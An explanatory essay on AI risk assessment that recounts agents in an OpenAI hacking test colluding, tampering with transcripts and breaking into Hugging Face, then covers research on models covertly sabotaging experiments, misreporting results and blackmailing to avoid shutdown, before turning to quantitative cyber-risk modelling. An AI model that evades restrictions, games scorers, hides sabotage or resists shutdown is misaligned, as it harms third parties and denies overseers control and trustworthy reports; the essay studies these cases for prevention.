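On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

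OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were all supposed to work in isolation.

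Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, with access to about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, running their own commands inside the company's production systems and downloading private code. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

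The attack grew out of a test that many agents could not pass honestly. METR cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that produced the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got the flag by cheating. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and got full marks. Instead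 they spent days on schemes to fool the supposed scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly to look for clues about how it worked.

This is METR's reading of the motive, whereas OpenAI's is that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR had AI models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. 97 of the agents expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR's staff didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and the labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind some of the attackers. METR also thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

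METR's reading still seems better supported, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Which reading is right matters for prevention. If the agents mainly wanted answers, OpenAI could have reduced the temptation by keeping answers off the internet, but if they mainly wanted to get past an imaginary scorer, it would have done better to remove the impossible tasks and tell the agents how it was marking their work.

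Accounts also differ on whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found agents repeatedly writing in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. One of them went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Both accounts can be right, since an agent may know that it lacks permission without wanting to cause damage. One agent declined to take part because the activity was malicious. METR's search found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

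### What each framing would have suggested

A team worried about malicious users would not have predicted the attack, since there was no malicious user, but that team's defences might still have stopped much of it. METR thinks OpenAI's filters for dangerous cybersecurity activity would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had not turned the filters off for the test. In OpenAI's later experiments, using the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This supports the claim that defences against opponents also work against accidents, although the claim is of little use for a test that requires switching those defences off.

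A team worried about scheming models would have done better. It would have expected agents to break rules knowingly, cooperate with copies of themselves and perhaps falsify records, and they did all of this. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% managed it in small tests. The team would probably have misjudged the agents' aim, which was to deceive an automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. Still, a developer who suspected scheming would have wanted strong isolation and someone reading the agents' reasoning, and both would have been useful whatever the agents' aim.

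A team that saw this as an attack exercise would have expected the models to be good at hacking and worried about criminals getting access to them after release. It would have had no particular reason to consider an attack on a bystander during the exercise.

METR says the exercise itself contributed to the hazard. Impossible tasks push agents to look for ways to cheat, hacking tasks push them towards outside software and websites, and OpenAI ran enormous numbers of agents at once, some for several days. But OpenAI's timeline shows the same behaviour in tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. A few days later, agents that needed a missing protein database began leaving notes to ask whether others had it. OpenAI also found that training had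 sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and that such behaviour became more common during one training run. It seems that the agents already had this tendency and that the exercise gave them more skill, more time and more dangerous tools to act on it.

OpenAI describes the incident as misalignment in an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination was not that rare, because a milder form had already occurred in May.

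Staff had several chances to interrupt it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using, and OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weakness and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents set up their new message board. The leaders in charge of incident response had not realized that the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

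People who picture the model as the opponent tend to start the pathway to a failure with the model's actions. The step "An engineer looks at the alarm and lets the test continue" also belongs in the pathway, and somebody could have written it down in advance. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and at the time the July outage must have looked like an ordinary security problem with an ordinary fix.

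METR's report isn't enough to determine how much these decisions mattered. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and those dates excluded the May training incidents. METR and OpenAI also agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

### Coherent aims or a mess

How much developers should worry about scheming depends partly on an empirical question. When more capable models fail, do they consistently pursue a wrong aim, or do they just make a mess? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as variance's share of the total:

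$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 errs in the same direction every time, so it has a squared bias of 16, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is equally inaccurate, but it is right on average, so it has no bias, a variance of 16 and an incoherence of 1.

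Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, coding problems and questions about safety. In all settings, failures became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on hard ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

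This is useful evidence that not every serious failure will have a plan behind it, but there are some problems with taking it as evidence against scheming.

Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model gets steadier. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has 0.02 and 0.04, its incoherence is 67%, even though its variance is less than half as large. (These numbers are invented.)

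A more serious problem appears if somebody applies the measure to a yes-or-no outcome such as sabotage. Suppose a model sabotages its work in a fraction $p$ of runs, when the right number is zero. The squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2 + p(1-p)} = 1 - p$$

A model that carefully sabotages one run in a hundred, perhaps because it waits for a good opportunity, would have an incoherence of 99%. The measure can't distinguish this model from one that occasionally ruins a run by accident. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with no obvious opportunity to scheme, so this doesn't undermine their measurements, but it limits what a developer can infer from them about scenario E.

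Lynch and colleagues looked directly for purposeful misbehaviour. In 2025 they reported models blackmailing a user in simulations to avoid a shutdown. For their 2026 case studies, they used an automated auditor to simulate jobs, revised the scenarios until they found failures, and then ran each one 20 times per model. They separate harmful compliance, in which a model goes along with a harmful request, from misalignment, in which it acts on its own motivation against its instructions. For apparent misalignment, they also ask whether the model made an ordinary mistake or understood the conflict and went ahead.

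In the laboratory scenario, a model is the main research agent on a project. It objects to an experiment that would interfere with another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one transcript, it reasoned that open resistance would fail, deliberately made the experiment ineffective, reported a successful run, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

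Only one of the other eleven models interfered covertly, and it did so once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but it told the team.

Twenty runs is a small sample. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 covert cases in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate between 34% and 74%, and zero in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. They also developed this scenario partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might have failed in a version designed around them. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real laboratory.

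At least one case occurred outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a change to a public software project and, after a volunteer maintainer rejected it, published an attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

The Hugging Face agents showed signs of both coherence and incoherence. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in, which looks much more like a shared direction than random behavior. Yet METR found that many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and the whole effort was based on a false belief about the scorer. Random mistakes by 700 separate agents mostly go in different directions, but when the agents can read one another's messages, one agent's lucky discovery or bad idea can redirect hundreds of others within hours. A measure of incoherence over separate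 attempts would miss this effect.

### Writing a companion for each attack

Developers can keep their attack scenarios and write companion scenarios for them. To write a companion, they take the harm at the end of an attack scenario, remove the attacker, and ask how the same harm could result from error, good-faith use, organisational drift or interactions between several parties. Organisational drift is a series of small, individually reasonable decisions that together erode a safeguard.

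Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk managers need to consider intended uses, unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. A team that has been thinking about criminals may go straight to misuse, so good-faith use deserves its own column.

Here are companions for the invented developer's three attack scenarios.

| Harm to keep fixed | Error | Good-faith use | Organisational drift | Several parties interacting |
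|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C.** Strangers get a company's customer records | The agent saves a backup in a public folder | A hired security tester lets the agent run, and it posts real records in a public bug report | The developer removes one permission prompt after another because customers find them annoying, and the agent publishes records without asking | A customer's agent and a supplier's agent each send what the other asks for, until the records are on a public page |
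| **E.** The company relies on a faulty safety experiment and releases an unsafe system | The model mixes up two columns of data | A researcher asks the model to tidy up noisy results, and it deletes the failures | Staff repeat every experiment at first, then one in ten, then none | The contractor tests one version while the product team releases another |
| **F.** Strangers run the model without its safeguards | An engineer uploads the weights to a public site | A research partner removes the safety training for a study and shares the result | Old copies pile up on forgotten machines, and the company sells one without wiping it | The cloud provider moves a backup while the developer changes its access rules, and the backup becomes public |

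The boxes about decisions inside the company will probably be harder to fill than the others. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States about scenarios covering 12 kinds of AI failure. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a model's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with design and release choices, such as how developers collect data. A safety team should do better than members of the public, but a team that is stuck can use the paper's categories. Li and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise in design, development and evaluation, release or use, and the team can go through those stages one at a time.

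Eight people can't study twelve companions in depth before a release, so each should be only a sentence or two at this point. The team then checks, row by row, which of its planned safeguards would still work. For F, the alarm on large transfers would catch both the thief and the careless engineer, but not the machine that the company sold. That companion needs a different safeguard, such as a register of every copy of the weights, so it should go back on the longer list as a separate scenario.

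In row E, repeating the experiment without the model would expose deliberate sabotage as well as the mixed-up columns and the deleted failures, so the team can adopt this safeguard without first deciding whether the model is a schemer. The row is more awkward because the same safeguard disappears in the drift companion. Somebody has to be responsible for making sure the repeats still happen a year from now.

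## Estimating the likelihood and harm of one scenario

The invented developer's safety team knows how scenario C, the criminal intrusion, could unfold, but not how likely it is or how much harm it would do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published a method for estimating both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps. An analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into parameters, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators of what an AI system can do, uses them to estimate how much risk AI adds, and combines the results by simulation. The method has been tested mostly on cybercrime, so scenario C is a suitable case for it. All the developer's figures below are illustrative.

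### Choosing a scenario and breaking it into parameters

Murray and colleagues classify cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. They rate attackers on a scale from RAND, a research institute, that runs from OC1 (an amateur's attempt) to OC5 (a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states). Their example categories allow 560 combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour attacks that have been common and that AI could make easier, more frequent or possible for the first time.

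For scenario C, the team settles on groups of about ten experienced criminals, roughly OC3, who break into a mid-sized company through its public website and steal customer records. This is narrower than the team's original scenario. Murray and colleagues also found that they had to narrow a scenario somewhat before anyone could credibly estimate it.

The team then needs the number of groups $N$, the attempts each makes in a year $A$, the probability of each step $p_i$, and the damage from a successful attack $D$:

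$$\text{expected loss per year} = N \times A \times p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \times D$$

Murray and colleagues keep $N$ and $A$ separate because AI might attract people who would not otherwise have attacked, or let existing criminals work faster.

Deciding how finely to divide the attack is harder. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a test of an AI system. But an expert asked a broad question, such as whether the group will get in, can draw on a general sense of how often such groups succeed by any route, while an analyst who lists specific routes will miss some. Experts may also picture a different mechanism at each step, so their combined estimates may not correspond to any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues generally split the attack until an expert could estimate each step, and leave out any step an attacker could skip.

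The team divides the scenario into three steps: the group finds a usable weakness in the website, gets into the company's network through it, and copies the customer records out before anyone stops it.

### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is the risk without the AI system, and the uplift is the risk the system adds. The developer needs to estimate both, because criminals stole customer records long before AI could help them, and withholding the model would prevent only the uplift.

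| Scenario C (illustrative figures) | Without AI | With the model | With the third step corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (10 groups, 2 each) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Finds a weakness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gets into the network | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steals the records | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Successes per year | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 2% | 5% | 22% |
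| Damage per success | $300M | $300M | $300M |
| Expected loss per year | $6M | $15M | $75M |

In the first two columns, the model only helps with getting into the network. That raises the expected loss from $6 million to $15 million, so the uplift is $9 million.

The last column shows an easy mistake, which is to measure the third step at companies unlike the ones criminals get into. Suppose the team took its 0.02 for that step from exercises in which hired testers started inside the networks of randomly chosen companies. Criminals get into only about one in eight of the companies they try (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125), and those companies probably have poor defences throughout. The testers' success rate could be 10% at these companies and under 1% at the others and still average 2%. The correct number for the third step is then 0.10, which multiplies both the expected loss and the uplift by five,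 to $75 million and $45 million.

In general, each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. With $s_i$ for success at step $i$ and a vertical bar for "given":

$$P(s_1, s_2, s_3) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2)$$

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a companion study that applies the method to nine attacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ask experts to condition their estimate for each step only on the step immediately before it. They argue that this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier steps, since an attack fails if any step fails. But the two are equivalent only if experts take success at the previous step to mean that all the earlier ones succeeded too. That assumption is safe in scenario C, because attackers can't get in through a weakness they haven't found, but it is less safe for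 an attack with a dozen steps that can happen in different orders.

The method estimates baseline numbers from past attack rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist then reviews the estimates. Reviewers may accept whatever numbers they are given, so Murray and colleagues showed one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers, and a reviewer who notices falsified numbers could still accept an honest estimate that is wrong.

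### From test scores to probabilities

The developer can't watch criminals use a model it hasn't released. It could run an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI, but such studies cost a lot and go out of date with the next model. Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

The cyber study considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 exercises that require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a flag. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report security holes. Most of the others used multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble an attack, or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

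To estimate how likely criminals using an AI system are to break into a company, analysts have to convert the system's benchmark score into a probability. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask specialists how likely a criminal group is to complete a given step of the attack if this is the hardest task its AI system can solve more than 90% of the time. The answers give a curve relating benchmark scores to probabilities, which analysts can use for new models without consulting the specialists again.

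This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Murray and colleagues follow a protocol called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts make estimates alone, discuss their differences as a group, and then revise their estimates alone. The organisers combine the revised estimates. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi study, in which anonymous panellists see one another's reasons over several rounds and may change their answers. Estimating alone first should keep a confident speaker from determining everyone's estimates, and the discussion can reveal that two people have understood the question differently.

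For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The best guess and the range make up a three-point estimate. Suppose an expert on scenario C puts the chance of getting into the network at 0.22, and is 90% confident that it lies between 0.11 and 0.42. An analyst can represent this belief with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

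$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With α = 5 and β = 15, the curve peaks at 0.22, has 90% of its area between 0.11 and 0.42, and has a mean of 0.25. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

Damage can exceed 1, so Murray and colleagues use a stretched version of the Beta distribution, called PERT. If $a$ is the minimum, $m$ the most likely value and $b$ the maximum, the mean is

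$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A minimum of $50 million, a most likely value of $200 million and a maximum of $950 million give the mean of $300 million in the table. Experts aren't usually certain of their extremes, so in practice Murray and colleagues adjust the minimum and maximum to fit the experts' stated confidence. Using the best guesses of 0.22 and $200 million instead of the means would cut scenario C's expected loss from $15 million to $8.8 million.

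### Combining the estimates

A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for every parameter from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw for scenario C might be 0.61, 0.18 and 0.035 for the three steps and $240 million for the damage, which gives an expected loss of $18.4 million. The next might be 0.44, 0.29, 0.008 and $410 million, which gives $8.4 million. The spread of these results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

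Murray and colleagues take all the values in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.1 each and a second expert gives them 0.5 each. Multiplying each expert's probabilities gives overall estimates of 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Averaging the experts' probabilities for each step first would give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and hide that one expert's overall estimate is 25 times the other's.

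The spread covers possible values of the average yearly loss, not the range of losses that could occur in a particular year. Even if every draw for scenario C came out at exactly $15 million, about 95 years in 100 would have no loss, and most of the others would have one loss of $300 million. Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages". They would need a second layer of simulation to capture chance variation from year to year, which they list as a possible extension.

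The simulation runs on a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and quantities in which an arrow from one to another means that the second depends on the first. The team could add "the company has poor defences" to scenario C, with arrows to the second and third steps. If the team then learned that a group had got in, it would consider poor defences more likely, and therefore a successful theft more likely too. A simple fault tree can't do this. In the cyber study, the main shared cause is the benchmark score, which affects many of the steps. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues didn't model correlations whose cause they couldn't identify.

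Jackson and colleagues describe two limitations of Bayesian networks. The arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to each other. The number of probabilities required for an event can also grow exponentially with the number of causes, so an event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities.

### Nine models of cybercrime

The nine attacks in the cyber study range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. Murray and colleagues estimated the risk of each with no helpful AI, with the best AI systems of October 2025, and with a system that could solve every benchmark task they used.

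Human experts estimated only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against a small company. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make per round, covering ten parameters at five levels of difficulty. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

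With the AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most in the amateur's fraud. With AI that could solve every task, it was significantly higher still. The results did not consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from attacks succeeding more often or doing more damage. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

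In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against a large company, adding AI lowered the expected loss, possibly because Claude, in its role as expert, judged that current AI tools would hinder a skilled attacker. But Claude also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower an estimate by itself. If the range for scenario C's damage shrank to between $150 million and $250 million around the same best guess of $200 million, the mean would fall from $300 million to $200 million. The narrower ranges probably explain at least part of the reduction in expected loss.

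On the one scenario that both groups estimated, Claude's step probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. The calculation multiplies these three quantities, so the differences compound. If all three were 70% lower, the product would be 0.3³ = 0.027 times the human figure, or about one thirty-seventh of it. In the study, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

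It isn't clear whether Claude or the human experts were closer to the truth. Claude sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although its instructions said that the system could also solve all the easier tasks. But one human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The experts also disagreed most with one another about the same quantities on which Claude differed from them. A developer short of experts might reasonably use a language model to draft the step probabilities and have the experts estimate the quantities.

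Developers can also use the models to find where an increase comes from, which helps them choose a fix. Murray and colleagues divide the increase among its causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory. When the parameters multiply together, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. Suppose the invented developer's model made entry 2.5 times as likely and also attracted five more groups, which would multiply attempts by 1.5. Easier entry would account for about 69% of the increase ($\ln 2.5 / \ln 3.75$) and the extra groups for 31%.

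### How the estimates could mislead

A figure like $15 million is several guesses multiplied together, though it can look like a measurement. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still useful because they let people find exactly where they disagree and discover that they were wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, something in the model needs fixing. A prediction of "significant" damage is harder to check, because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

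That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not a reason to trust them. The ranges don't fully solve the problem either, because experts give them assuming the model's structure is right. Some participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, since it may give a false sense of accuracy.

A more definite problem is that the estimate includes only the attack routes in the diagram. Analysts can add a "leak" term to a Bayesian network, which is the probability that the attack succeeds by a route not shown. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it matters. In scenario C, if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding by an unlisted route, such as bribing an employee, that would add about $6 million a year to the estimate, as much as the whole baseline.

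The choice of scenarios has a similar gap. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues acknowledged that they had favoured familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking on its own initiative. They thought this might be justified because new kinds of attack would probably be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This one incident doesn't refute their claim, since ordinary criminals may still have caused most of the year's losses, but all nine models include only human attackers. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many such estimates as lower bounds. A developer can use a lower bound to help compare two fixes, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

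Benchmarks are weak evidence about crime. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well a model can deceive an employee, which several of the nine attacks depend on. Murray and colleagues respond that more direct experiments are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage, and that no experiment can measure a system that doesn't exist yet. They also warn that every estimate in every scenario will be too low if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability or if the model deliberately does badly. They expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if it were included in the network.

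A long chain of steps can also make a disaster look much less likely than it is. Ten steps with a probability of 0.5 each multiply to about one in a thousand. If each step's probability is actually 0.8 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the product is about one in nine. The main protection is to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues also leave out optional steps and try not to count the same obstacle twice, as would happen if the attacker had to evade antivirus software at entry and again under a separate heading. These precautions are sensible but hard to follow. An expert estimating the tenth step has to imagine a group that has already overcome nine obstacles, and ignore how unlikely that seemed.

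Other simplifications push the estimate up. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system, on the grounds that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. If the invented developer's account checks stopped half the groups from using its model, those groups would still attack, but without it. The uplift would fall from $9 million to $4.5 million, and the total would fall to $10.5 million.

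Finally, these models leave out how attackers and defenders react to each other. If intrusions became more profitable, more groups would probably attempt them, and companies would spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the yearly loss directly might implicitly allow for both effects, but the developer couldn't see where the risk came from. The team can use both methods with little extra work by asking two experts for a total before showing them the breakdown. If the two methods give answers that differ by a factor of ten, the team should find out why before using either.

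### Validating a model of something that hasn't happened

These risks are hard to estimate because there are few past cases, and the estimates are hard to check for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. Researchers can show that a risk model is accurate only by comparing it with outcomes, but the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes. Even for cybercrime, reports of damage vary so much between sources that it is hard to test a model on past years. The baseline of cybercrime without AI is also getting harder to observe. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will find fewer attacks that they can confidently say were carried out without it.

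Workshop participants did not agree on a standard of validation, but they suggested some partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst changes one input at a time and watches the result. If the invented developer thinks the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 20, scenario C's expected loss ranges from $7.5 million to $30 million. If the third step could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.10, the loss ranges from $3.75 million to $75 million. The team should therefore spend its next week on the third step. This check shows which errors would matter most, though it can't establish that any of the numbers is right.

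Researchers can also test a single part of a model. A randomised trial could measure how often novices complete one step of an attack with and without an AI system, and an analyst could check the experts' estimate against the result. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before such trials take place, which would be a fairer test than explaining the results afterwards. They also hope that security firms will notice changes in real attacks. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. But AI systems and criminal tactics are changing quickly, so it would be hard to attribute a rise to any particular level of AI capability.

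Another suggestion is to build several risk models on different assumptions. If two of them give different yearly losses but both rank account checks above better filters, the developer can act on the ranking with more confidence, though the two may share a mistake. Participants were especially worried about one shared source of error, the use of language models to estimate the risks of language models. A more capable language model might recognise what its answers are for and skew them.

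Jackson and colleagues find tracking assumptions more practical. The invented developer would record its assumption of ten groups, the evidence for it, and its confidence in that evidence. It would revise the estimate when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only once a year.

### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

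Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. They point out that such a scenario still has an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. This is true of scenario E, in which the model undermines safety research, but the team would have much less information to put into the calculation.

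Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario has no baseline in the usual sense, because a model can't sabotage research unless it is present. Counting how often human researchers ruin experiments would tell the developer little about how often a model might do so on purpose. Jackson and colleagues add that loss of control has no past cases to learn from and no shared catalogue of steps like the one security experts use to describe attacks.

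The model's attempts are also much less independent than those of separate criminal groups. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that training has given the model a hidden aim, and that a model with this aim would sabotage 100 experiments a year. The expected number is then one a year. If criminals acting independently also averaged one attack a year, the chance of at least one attack in a given year would be about 63%. The chance that the model sabotages any experiments is only 1%, but if it does, the developer faces 100 sabotaged experiments that year. The steps are not independent either, because a model that can hide its work from one reviewer can probably hide it from the next.

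Test scores are less trustworthy here too. A criminal has no influence over a model's Cybench score, but a model that intends to sabotage research may have a reason to look harmless or incompetent when people test it.

The team can still estimate the parts of scenario E that depend on people. It can check its records for how often somebody repeats an experiment without the model, and how often a repeat has exposed a mistake. It has no comparable evidence for the first step, in which training gives the model an aim its developers did not intend.

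## Which failures expert panels rank highest

When a safety team has little evidence of its own, as with the first step of scenario E, it can look at what outside experts worry about. In late 2025 and mid-2026, two large panels answered questions about AI disasters. Both considered AI systems in general rather than one company's product, and their answers appear to conflict.

### The Delphi study

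*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, and these are the definitions for two of them.

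| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight include privacy, democratic norms and damage to the environment. A worldwide collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied.

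Experts answered for two possible futures. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue as they do now, with no further safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
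|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The order within the top five means very little, since the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap. The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so they indicate how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but not whether the experts as a group are too worried or not worried enough.

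Mean severity is an awkward basis for a ranking anyway. If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, it is

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Averaging severity levels treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor. For example, a hypothetical risk that is equally likely to be substantial or severe has a mean severity of 3.5. So does one with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for the five levels from negligible to catastrophic. But if all the harm were financial, the expected loss would be at most about $5 billion for the first risk and at least $30 billion for the second.

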